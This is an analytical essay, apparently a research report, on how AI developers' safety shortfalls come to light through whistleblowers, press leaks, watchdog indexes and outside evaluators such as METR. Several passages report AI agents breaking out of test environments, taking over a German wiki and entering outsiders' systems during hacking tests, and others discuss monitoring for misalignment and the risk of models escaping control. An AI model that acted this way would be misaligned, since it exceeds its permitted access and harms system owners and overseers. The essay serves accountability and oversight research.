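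*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (2018), by Call, Martin and colleagues, compared enforcement actions over false accounts with and without an employee whistleblower. Those with a whistleblower began sooner and ended with higher penalties and longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may have helped investigators, or worse frauds may have driven more employees to speak. Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing* (2017) comes closer to showing an effect on companies. After an employee's allegation, companies had fewer accounting irregularities than similar companies without one, and the difference lasted at least two years.

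Stubben and Welch, in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), studied records from a company that runs hotlines for other firms. Companies whose staff made more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Frequent reports may therefore be a sign that staff trust the hotline, and an absence of reports does not necessarily mean that nothing is wrong. The number of reports made through the anonymous channels that SB 53 requires would likewise be hard to interpret unless readers also knew how managers dealt with them.

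### What carries over to AI developers

Of these findings, those about insiders probably apply best to AI developers. An engineer comes across a shortened test during ordinary work, just as an accountant comes across a false invoice, and both risk their jobs by reporting what they find. Judging by Sarbanes-Oxley, SB 53's protection from retaliation may not by itself lead many more people to report wrongdoing. Rewards on the SEC's model would require larger penalties, because 30% of SB 53's $1 million maximum is $300,000, whereas OpenAI's departing staff risked equity probably worth millions.

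Some insiders could try to use securities law, which bans untrue statements of material fact and omissions that make other statements misleading. More than a third of the frauds in the 2010 study involved failing to tell investors about some other legal violation, as at Sotheby's. A false safety claim could violate securities law if it mattered to investors, but many skipped precautions would not affect the company's value unless something went wrong.

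The detection rate for corporate wrongdoing applies poorly to AI developers' safety claims. Accounting has detailed standards, so two experts will often agree on whether a company's books are wrong. Safety claims leave much more room for dispute. Whether OpenAI broke its 20% computing pledge depends on how one reads the pledge, and its dispute with the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex depends on the wording of a framework. Two careful people could therefore count different numbers of shortfalls, even before dividing by a detection rate to estimate the total.

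AI safety also has fewer people whose job or profit depends on finding a problem. Auditors, analysts, short sellers, shareholders and the SEC exposed nearly half (74) of the 152 frauds detected from outside management. They could work from audited accounts, and some made money when the share price fell. Few of these groups have a counterpart that checks a claim about how long a safety team tested a model. This suggests that false safety claims are detected less often than accounting fraud, but these figures can't show how much less often, because employees or reporters might have exposed some of the same frauds later.

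A single detection rate for all safety claims would be misleading, because some are much easier to check than others. Suppose the public knows of ten late or missing documents and two broken promises about resources. If outsiders notice every late or missing document but only one in ten broken resource promises, the true numbers are 10 and 20. Someone relying on the public record would think documents were the main problem, even though broken resource promises were twice as common. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

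The Andersen method needs a group of companies that come under scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their own conduct. Outsiders' intensive search for traces of OpenAI's agents in 2026 does not meet this condition, because the agents' conduct prompted it and it covered only one company. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing claims at random and checking each one fully. If it checked 50 claims and found 12 to be false, 3 of which were already publicly known to be false, the estimated detection rate would be 25%. With only 12 false claims, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 57%, so a useful estimate would take several hundred checks. The European Union's AI Office could already demand the information needed for such checks.

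## Which developers' shortfalls become public and which do not

Outsiders can estimate how many shortfalls an industry hides and still be wrong about which companies are hiding them. Before an insider's account of a shortfall reaches the public, it usually has to pass six steps:

1. The company made a promise precise enough for someone to show that it broke it.
2. An insider knows about the breach.
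3. That person is willing and able to speak.
4. They reach a reporter who takes them seriously.
5. The reporter can corroborate the account.
6. An editor thinks readers will care.

The chance that a shortfall gets through all six steps is the product of the chances at each step, counting only the cases that reached it. Small differences at each step therefore compound. If a company's shortfalls pass each step 89% of the time, about half become public (0.89^6 ≈ 0.50). At 61% per step, about one in twenty does (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05).

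Some shortfalls take a shorter route. A missing model card needs no insider, and neither did the agents' edits to the German wiki.

### How the better firm can look worse

Suppose firm A has four shortfalls, each with a 50% chance of exposure, and firm B has 20, each with a 5% chance. On average the public will learn of two at A and one at B, and will conclude that A is less trustworthy, even though B has five times as many shortfalls.

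Chance will seldom correct the mistake. If each shortfall comes out or stays hidden independently of the others, the public sees more shortfalls at A than at B about 66% of the time, equal numbers about 20% of the time, and more at B only about 14% of the time.

In practice, a company that has been exposed once is more likely to be exposed again than one that nobody has written about, which probably makes the problem worse. After the first story, other insiders know which reporter to call, and editors know that the subject draws readers. For example, Kelsey Piper's second and much fuller report on OpenAI's exit papers came only five days after her first.

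### The OpenAI Files

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, leaders and culture. It drew on hundreds of sources, including legal complaints, open letters, social media posts and press reports, according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). News outlets had already published much of the material, as Nolan pointed out in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (2025). OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

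The two groups are campaigners, and their press release accused Sam Altman of having "repeatedly lied". Filonov, writing on the site Oninvest, quotes their statement that they took no money or help from Elon Musk, Anthropic or any other competitor of OpenAI. The statement addresses the suspicion that a rival paid for the work, but the collection is still of little use for comparing companies because it covers only one.

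The Files add few new facts about OpenAI, but they show how much material about the company had piled up by 2025. Almost every condition that helps expose a developer's shortfalls is unusually strong in OpenAI's case. It has made many promises, and its pledge of computing power included a figure that former staff could contradict. So many of its safety researchers left in 2024 that reporters had plenty of people to call. Many of them could stay in the field because Anthropic was hiring. Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman's *‘Gambling with our lives’* notes that Anthropic itself began when OpenAI employees left over safety. Musk's lawsuit forced the release of memos and testimony that no reporter had obtained. ChatGPT is also so widely used that a story about OpenAI needs little introduction.

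Former OpenAI staff also raise complaints that have little to do with safety claims. Suchir Balaji left in August 2024 after nearly four years because he had concluded the company was breaking copyright law, according to Fortune (2024). Such stories add to the public record on OpenAI but contain no information about its tests.

### Exposures compared with index scores

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index grades nine developers and lists each one's known whistleblower cases, leaks and disputes over non-disparagement agreements, which allows a rough comparison across companies. The scores below run from 0 to 4.3.

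| Developer | How evidence of shortfalls has mainly come out | Disputes and leaks listed by the institute | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff posts, its own changed documents | Non-disparagement terms, since dropped | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Leaks, insiders, lawsuits, outside researchers, public documents | Exit agreements, *Right to Warn* letter, a safety executive's dismissal | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Public documents | Several employment disputes | 2.01 |
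| Meta | One large leak, public documents | A former director's memoir, contract terms ruled illegal | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (China) | Public documents | None | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | None known | Dismissal of an employee who reported a sexual assault | 0.87 |
| xAI | Public documents | A leak about staff privacy | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek (China) | None known | None | 0.47 |
| Mistral (France) | Public documents | None | 0.33 |

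Exposures do not track poor safety practice. OpenAI has by far the longest record of exposures but ranks second for safety practice, while the three companies with nothing listed rank fifth, eighth and ninth.

The panel saw the list of disputes before it graded, though, so its scores are not an independent measure. The Future of Life Institute also counts having few leaks as a sign of good practice, reasoning that staff are getting their problems solved internally. DeepSeek meets that criterion, although it is not publicly known whether its staff have ever raised a problem. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret a lack of reports. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that no retaliation had been reported.

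xAI may have no safety researchers who could notice that a safety test was cut short, or resign over it. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. The only xAI leak on the institute's list concerned a request that more than 200 employees record their faces to train the Grok model. Yet the institute's score for xAI fell from 1.17 in December 2025 to 0.65 in July 2026. Reviewers criticised the company for Grok's mass production of sexualised images, including images of minors, a failure that outsiders could see for themselves.

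Meta shows how a company can make the third step harder. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, wrote a critical memoir, an emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting it or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Her case did not involve model testing, but it could discourage people who leave Meta's AI teams from speaking out.

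Google's case is the hardest to explain because its policy protects staff who speak to the media, yet no known leak describes how long anyone tested a Gemini model. The institute rated Google's whistleblowing policy 5.6 out of 10, slightly above OpenAI's 5.4, and gave it full marks for protecting staff who go responsibly to the media after other channels fail. Anthropic got zero for this. The recent disputes listed for Google concern military contracts and the conduct of managers. Google may simply test its models properly. Its staff may also not know about the protection, since the institute gave the policy only 2 out of 10 for how easily people can find it.

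### The resignations of 2026

Two waves of public departures in 2026 widened the range of companies that insiders criticise. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, warned that "the world is in peril" but did not say why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Two of xAI's co-founders quit within 24 hours of each other, and CNN (2026) could not establish their reasons.

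On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Anthropic had largely avoided such rebukes until then, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Two senior researchers still at Anthropic backed parts of his account. One of them, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

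In the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon also wrote that senior people soften their language for the press but "express fear privately". He said staff at Anthropic believe that no other company will act responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology first. People who believe this have a reason to keep quiet about their employer's failings, because a scandal would help competitors they trust even less.

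David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in early October. In an essay in The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. He wrote that OpenAI was "failing to achieve the level of care" he thought necessary (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its testing systems and working more with outside testers.

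All this provides surprisingly little evidence of shortfalls. Coxon and Robinson made serious charges of recklessness, but in the published accounts neither names a particular promise that his employer broke without telling anyone. Hubinger's admission was candid, but it did not contradict any claim by Anthropic to have such a plan. A tally of resignations would measure how worried employees are and how free they feel to say so, which is worth knowing, but it would not measure how many promises were broken.

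### Did OpenAI simply break more promises?

OpenAI may also have more public shortfalls because it had more shortfalls, and some evidence for this doesn't depend on disgruntled staff. Microsoft confirmed the test in India, and the Australian government published its emails about the Medicare breach. OpenAI also threatened departing staff's vested equity in its exit papers, which Anthropic says it never did. Coxon, who worked at both companies, joined Anthropic because he considered it more cautious, and after leaving he still thought its staff understood the stakes better. But people who move from one rival to another have already decided which they prefer, so his comparison may be biased.

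Public documents provide a fairer test, because anyone can check any company's release dates. If OpenAI were generally worse at keeping promises, it should stand out there too, but it doesn't much. GPT-4o's system card had the longest delay of those with known dates, but Google, xAI and Meta also published documents late. xAI released a model that exceeded the company's own limit for lying. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but still had not published safety frameworks in June 2026, two years later.

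OpenAI dominates the record mainly for shortfalls that come to light only through a leak, a witness or a court. Selection bias would produce this pattern, but so would a company that completed its paperwork on time while testing carelessly, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Finding out whether the developers with more public shortfalls actually have more shortfalls would require scrutinizing every company equally hard. A regulator could ask each developer for the same records, such as the dates on which testing of its last five models began and ended. An anonymous survey could ask safety staff at every company whether they had seen their employer break a published commitment in the past year. A cruder method is to divide the number of shortfalls exposed at each company by the number of safety staff who have left it. If OpenAI still had several times as many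 per departure as other companies, its high turnover alone could not explain the difference.

For now, OpenAI's worst shortfalls are well documented, but the length of that record is a poor guide to whether Google or DeepSeek behaves better.

### Contracts and personalities

Readers need more help to follow a story about whether testers used an early checkpoint of a model than one about an executive who may have lied or a contract that threatens people's savings. Contracts are also easier to verify, so a story's subject affects the fifth step as well as the sixth. Nolan noted that much of *The OpenAI Files* concerns the company's leaders, particularly Altman. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI files reveal profit shift, leadership concerns, and safety failures* likewise covers OpenAI's restructuring and the controversies about its chief executive alongside the safety problems.

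OpenAI made one of the more important disclosures in the July 2026 index when it indicated that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". The Future of Life Institute recommends that the company evaluate the risks of such use beforehand. No other developer in the index disclosed how its outside testing relates to internal use, so anyone comparing the nine companies on this point would find fault only with OpenAI, because it disclosed its practice.

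Technical failures more often become public because the company announces them or because they damage someone else's computers. PBS reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real systems.

### Country and language

The institute found no public record of whistleblowers, leaks or contract disputes at DeepSeek or Z.ai, but Chinese employees do sometimes speak out. In 2021 an Alibaba employee said that a manager and a client had sexually assaulted her, and her post spread across the company's intranet and Chinese social media. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but later also dismissed the employee and ten colleagues who had publicised the case. The institute cites the Guardian and Deutsche Welle for this case, its only Chinese example, so it may have missed others that were reported only in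 Chinese.

News travels more easily from the United States to China. In October 2026 the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026) retold New York Magazine's interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (roughly, "Why are top AI researchers starting to defect from their own companies?"). Chinese readers can thus learn a good deal about dissent at these companies, but no comparable set of interviews about DeepSeek exists in Chinese or English.

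Chinese rules also require providers to report unlawful AI-generated content to the authorities, which need not tell the public. But censorship can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's public record of shortfalls is just as empty, and it operates in France, which has a free press and EU whistleblower protections. Mistral is smaller and less famous than OpenAI, and few reporters outside France cover it closely.

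### Launches and share sales

Stories also cluster around events that make a company newsworthy. *The OpenAI Files* came out while OpenAI was trying to restructure, and Coxon resigned while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An insider who wants to influence a company has the most leverage before investors commit their money, and editors are more likely to run the story then. But an employee with shares to sell has a reason to stay quiet, at least until the sale is over.

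Attention to one exposure also draws attention to the next. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that public interest in AI risk surged in the days after Coxon's post and rose further when chief executives called for a slowdown. Robinson's essay appeared less than a month later, when editors already knew that such stories attracted readers. A jump in the number of exposures that autumn is therefore weak evidence that companies had started behaving worse. A shortfall from a quiet month, at a company with nothing to launch, may never get the same attention.

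### The incentive to promise less

A developer can avoid shortfalls by keeping its promises or by making fewer. Suppose one company makes 20 promises and keeps 18, while another makes two and keeps one. Reporters who count broken promises will be harder on the first company, which broke two, than on the second, which broke one, even though the first kept 90% of its promises and the second only half.

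The reviewers for the July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at dangerous thresholds. Axios quoted them as complaining of "moving the goalposts". OpenAI's framework, for example, now lets the company adjust its requirements according to what competitors do. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard after a rival did, a watchdog would have trouble showing that the company had broken its word.

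It is less clear that fear of exposure caused the retreat. Anthropic said it retreated because less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone, and The Straits Times reports no suggestion that bad publicity played a part. A company would be unlikely to admit that motive, but competition alone is enough to explain the retreat.

OpenAI also changed its mission statement, which the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim took as a sign that it now put profit above the safety of its products, according to Fortune (2026). Outsiders lost little by this change, because they could never have checked a mission statement against a test log. They lose much more when a company replaces a numerical limit or a fixed deadline with a promise to consider the matter. Critics can still quote the four American companies' old pledges, but DeepSeek has never published a safety framework, so it has no such pledge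 to withdraw.

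## How the reports compare with later records and with reviews by evaluators

When a story about an AI developer first appears, readers have little to compare it with except the company's first reply. Later documents, admissions and testimony can provide a better test. The table uses these later records to check twelve reports, including one from 2023 about an OpenAI project called Q*.

| Report | Central claim | Evidence | First response | Later record |
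|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters, November 2023 | Staff warned OpenAI's board about Q* before it dismissed Altman | Two anonymous people | No comment | Qualified: the project was real, the letter is disputed |
| Vox, May 2024 | OpenAI threatened the equity of leavers who would not promise silence | Contracts and emails | It had never cancelled vested equity | Confirmed by OpenAI |
| Fortune, May 2024 | A safety team never got near 20% of OpenAI's compute | Six anonymous people, after Leike's posts | No comment | Supported by four more anonymous people, but no records |
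| New York Times, June 2024 | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval | A named former employee, second-hand | Microsoft denied using GPT-4 | Confirmed by Microsoft |
| Washington Post, July 2024 | OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's preparedness tests into a week | Three anonymous people | It "didn't cut corners" | Length confirmed by a company representative, adequacy disputed |
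| Wall Street Journal, September 2024 | GPT-4o exceeded a persuasion standard, as OpenAI found after launch | Anonymous people | The later tests were flawed | Unresolved |
| Wall Street Journal, March 2025 | Altman falsely said lawyers had cleared a model to skip review | Reporting on internal events | None known | Supported by Murati under oath, but she may have been the original source |
| Financial Times, April 2025 | Testers had only days for new models | Eight anonymous people | Automation had saved time | Partly supported by METR |
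| Reuters, August 2025 | Meta's rules allowed "sensual" chats with children | Internal document | Authentic, but "erroneous" | Confirmed by Meta |
| Midas Project, February 2026 | OpenAI released a model without required safeguards | Public documents | It was "confident" it had complied | No public ruling |
| Reuters, September 2026 | OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and officials kept quiet | Public edits, server logs, anonymous people | It could not respond to a report it had not seen | Agents confirmed by OpenAI, secrecy disputed |
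| Axios, November 2026 | Many staff think unreleased models are unsafe to release | More than two dozen anonymous people | Neither company denied it | Too recent |

Companies confirmed the main factual claim in five of the twelve reports. Three of those five reports rested on documents or public traces. In the other two, a company representative confirmed a single fact, such as the week of testing. The unresolved claims mostly concern internal quantities or the meaning of a rule.

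Only Microsoft flatly denied something it later admitted. OpenAI more often answered a slightly different claim. For example, after Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to cancel people's equity, the company said it had never cancelled anyone's. Koch quotes Altman as eventually saying of OpenAI's delays in disclosing its agents' break-ins, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

These results don't establish an error rate. If a share *p* of such stories were false, the chance that five picked at random would all prove true is (1 − *p*)^5, which is about 5% when *p* is 45%. These stories also weren't picked at random. Stories that are quickly disproved tend to drop out of later accounts, which makes the press look more accurate, while false stories about confidential matters such as computing power may stay unresolved for years.

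### The letter about Q*

On 22 November 2023, five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that several researchers had sent the directors a letter before the dismissal. Two people familiar with the matter said the letter warned of a discovery that could threaten humanity. They described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. The discovery involved Q*, a project whose model could reportedly solve some school-level mathematics problems. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the staff who wrote it did not respond to questions.

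The same day, The Verge cited a person familiar with the matter who contradicted this account, saying that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the dismissal. Reuters had also reported that OpenAI acknowledged the project and a letter in a message to staff. OpenAI's spokesperson said Murati had only told employees what the media stories were about, without commenting on their accuracy.

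The project was real. Altman called the story an "unfortunate leak" a week later, and Reuters reported in July 2024 that Q* had become Strawberry, the project behind OpenAI's o1 model. The evidence for the letter is weaker. No copy appears to have become public, even though Musk's lawyers spent months demanding documents about the dismissal. Directors and Sutskever have since explained the decision under oath, mostly by citing concerns about Altman's honesty and management. Researchers may still have written a letter that reached only one director, or none. But the claim that made the story famous, that fear of Q* helped bring Altman down, is probably wrong.

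Reuters was fairly open about how little it had, but it did not wait to see the document, as Dominic Gates did with Boeing.

Research on ordinary newspaper stories suggests that errors of detail are common. In *Accuracy Matters* (2005), the journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed 4,800 people cited by 14 American newspapers, who found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. That figure includes misspelled names and misleading emphasis as well as false claims, and people who dislike a story may be quick to call it inaccurate. It also comes from routine local coverage, which gets less checking than an investigation. Readers should expect some wrong dates, titles and numbers even in good stories about AI developers, but the 61% figure doesn't show how many of those stories are wrong. Maier later found that newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of the flawed stories he studied, so the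 lack of a correction is weak evidence that a story is accurate.

### METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment report

Evaluators who have a company's permission to look inside can avoid some of these problems. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is the fullest example so far.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models up to 15 July. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "low", up from "very low" in the previous report. This is the risk that a model will do serious harm by acting on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic gave METR a fuller internal version of the report, and three METR staff reviewed the section on this risk in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

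The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but unlike Anthropic, they relied mainly on the models' limited abilities and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will stop holding as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring of models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which even a careful outsider could not have concluded from the public report alone.

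Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on the internal report, so they could test its reasoning but not the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed only wording and some points of method.

### METR's assessment of AI-driven acceleration

The next project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was much more in-depth. It examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from AI helping with the research.

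Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that the scores included unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to those models.

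Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Bot Mutiny reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, which was a judgement rather than a measurement.

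AP (2026) summarised this as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The summary omitted the limit to well-specified tasks, much as descriptions of OpenAI's computing pledge had omitted the words "secured to date".

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is different from the company's rate of progress, since a quickly written experiment may still have to wait for a training run. But a reporter with only staff accounts, and no data to compare them with, could easily have published the 12-fold figure. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

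Readers can't check much of the rest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions covered material including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder now responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

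### Where METR and Anthropic differed

In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also called a true figure above two "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

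The public sentence fairly represented Anthropic's best guess but poorly conveyed how unsure the company was. The uncertainty mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that these models had already crossed this early warning threshold.

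Five days later Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so it did not concede that METR was right about July. Nobody had leaked the private wording, and without METR's access the public would probably not have known that the two versions differed.

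### What access buys

An evaluator can choose a question and then look for evidence, while a reporter usually has to start with whatever a source will share. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and which assessed the risk that AI agents used inside each company could start operating without its permission. METR could therefore cover Google, even though no known leak describes Google's model testing.

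Access also reveals things that nobody thought worth leaking or that nobody knew. In July, after a scan of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into outsiders' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed that the scan had missed a batch, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. This result comes from Anthropic itself, but newspapers almost never get to print such results because insiders have no reason to leak that a search found nothing.

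Anthropic had meanwhile told Congress in a letter that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and it later backed away from the letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the exchange in which Dario Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better.

### What access costs

An evaluator working inside a company can check only what the company agrees to. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the acceleration project, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Outsiders wanted almost exactly this information about OpenAI's 20% pledge, and METR couldn't get it from Anthropic even with inside access. Anthropic does publish some figures on its compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding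 the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and plans to have outsiders monitor them.

The company can also influence the text. METR (2026) wrote a summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 for the system card, and Anthropic could review and edit the draft before METR signed it off. METR had ten business days with the model and otherwise relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

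METR also depends on Anthropic in some ways. It took no payment for the acceleration project but used free access to Anthropic's models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR's staff have social ties to people at the companies and share a research centre with some of them, which Gyges thinks would disqualify an accountant from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

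The point about authority is the hardest to answer, as the dropped compute check shows. The charge of dependence is weaker than it looks, because METR has repeatedly published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. But readers can't tell whether METR held back other criticisms, and METR has acknowledged that objecting to redactions could affect its future access.

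METR's handling of secrecy has improved. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but the review did not judge whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence. By November, METR was listing the kinds of evidence that readers could not see.

### The White House accord and proposals for audits

On 29 September 2026, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Koch objects that under such a voluntary regime, a company shares only what it wants to. A company could keep a promise to "partner" with an evaluator while giving that evaluator very little access.

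Anthropic has gone further than that minimum. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the six evaluators can publish their conclusions without a veto, a right not included in the terms for the misalignment section's reviewers. The company can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Amodei has compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority and a bank can't remove them.

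Several proposals would strengthen auditors' position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, and colleagues, proposes a scale of "AI Assurance Levels" that runs from time-limited audits of a single system to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The FRONTIER Act in Congress and Governor Newsom's plan for California would also introduce outside checks. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October and would not have required evaluators to hold a licence. Mowshowitz considers the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and doubts that it was clearly better than nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

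Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks much of this is premature because companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly verify. A model may do well on alignment benchmarks because its training taught it to do well on them, and there is no settled way to measure whether it would try to escape human control. An auditor who certifies a claim about these risks is using their reputation to support an opinion.

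This is a strong objection to auditing the claim that a model is safe, but a much weaker one to auditing the claims that reporters have mostly investigated. Those concern matters of record, such as how many days testers had, which version of the model they tested, how many chips a team received and when staff learned of a break-in. An auditor could check them without any advance in the science.

### Using a leak to direct an audit

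Auditors with access still have to know what to ask for, as Musk's lawyers found with Sutskever's memo about Brockman. Researchers discovered the German wiki around the time METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in came out. If they had discovered it a month earlier, METR could have asked OpenAI to let it examine those weeks, which the terms of its review excluded, and told readers if OpenAI refused.

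Insiders can show evaluators which records to request even when their own evidence is too thin to settle anything. An auditor who has read Fortune's story on the computing pledge knows to ask for OpenAI's quarterly budgets and the log of refused requests. With those records, the auditor could quickly settle a question that ten anonymous people haven't settled in two years. For GPT-4o, the records to request are the timestamps on the test runs. Insider accounts also help regulators, because a company can't easily answer a subpoena with blog posts if the subpoena names the document.

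Using insiders' tips to choose which claims to check could make audits much more efficient. Suppose 5% of a company's safety claims are false and an auditor has time to check 20. Choosing at random, the auditor would expect to find one false claim. If 40% of insiders' tips are right, the auditor would expect to find eight by checking 20 tips. But an auditor who followed only tips would keep returning to the companies whose staff talk and would learn nothing about companies that produce no tips, such as DeepSeek, so some of the checks have to be random.

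Evaluators can also help reporters, judges and senators. METR's list of what it saw at Anthropic but could not publish gives them a fairly exact idea of which records exist.
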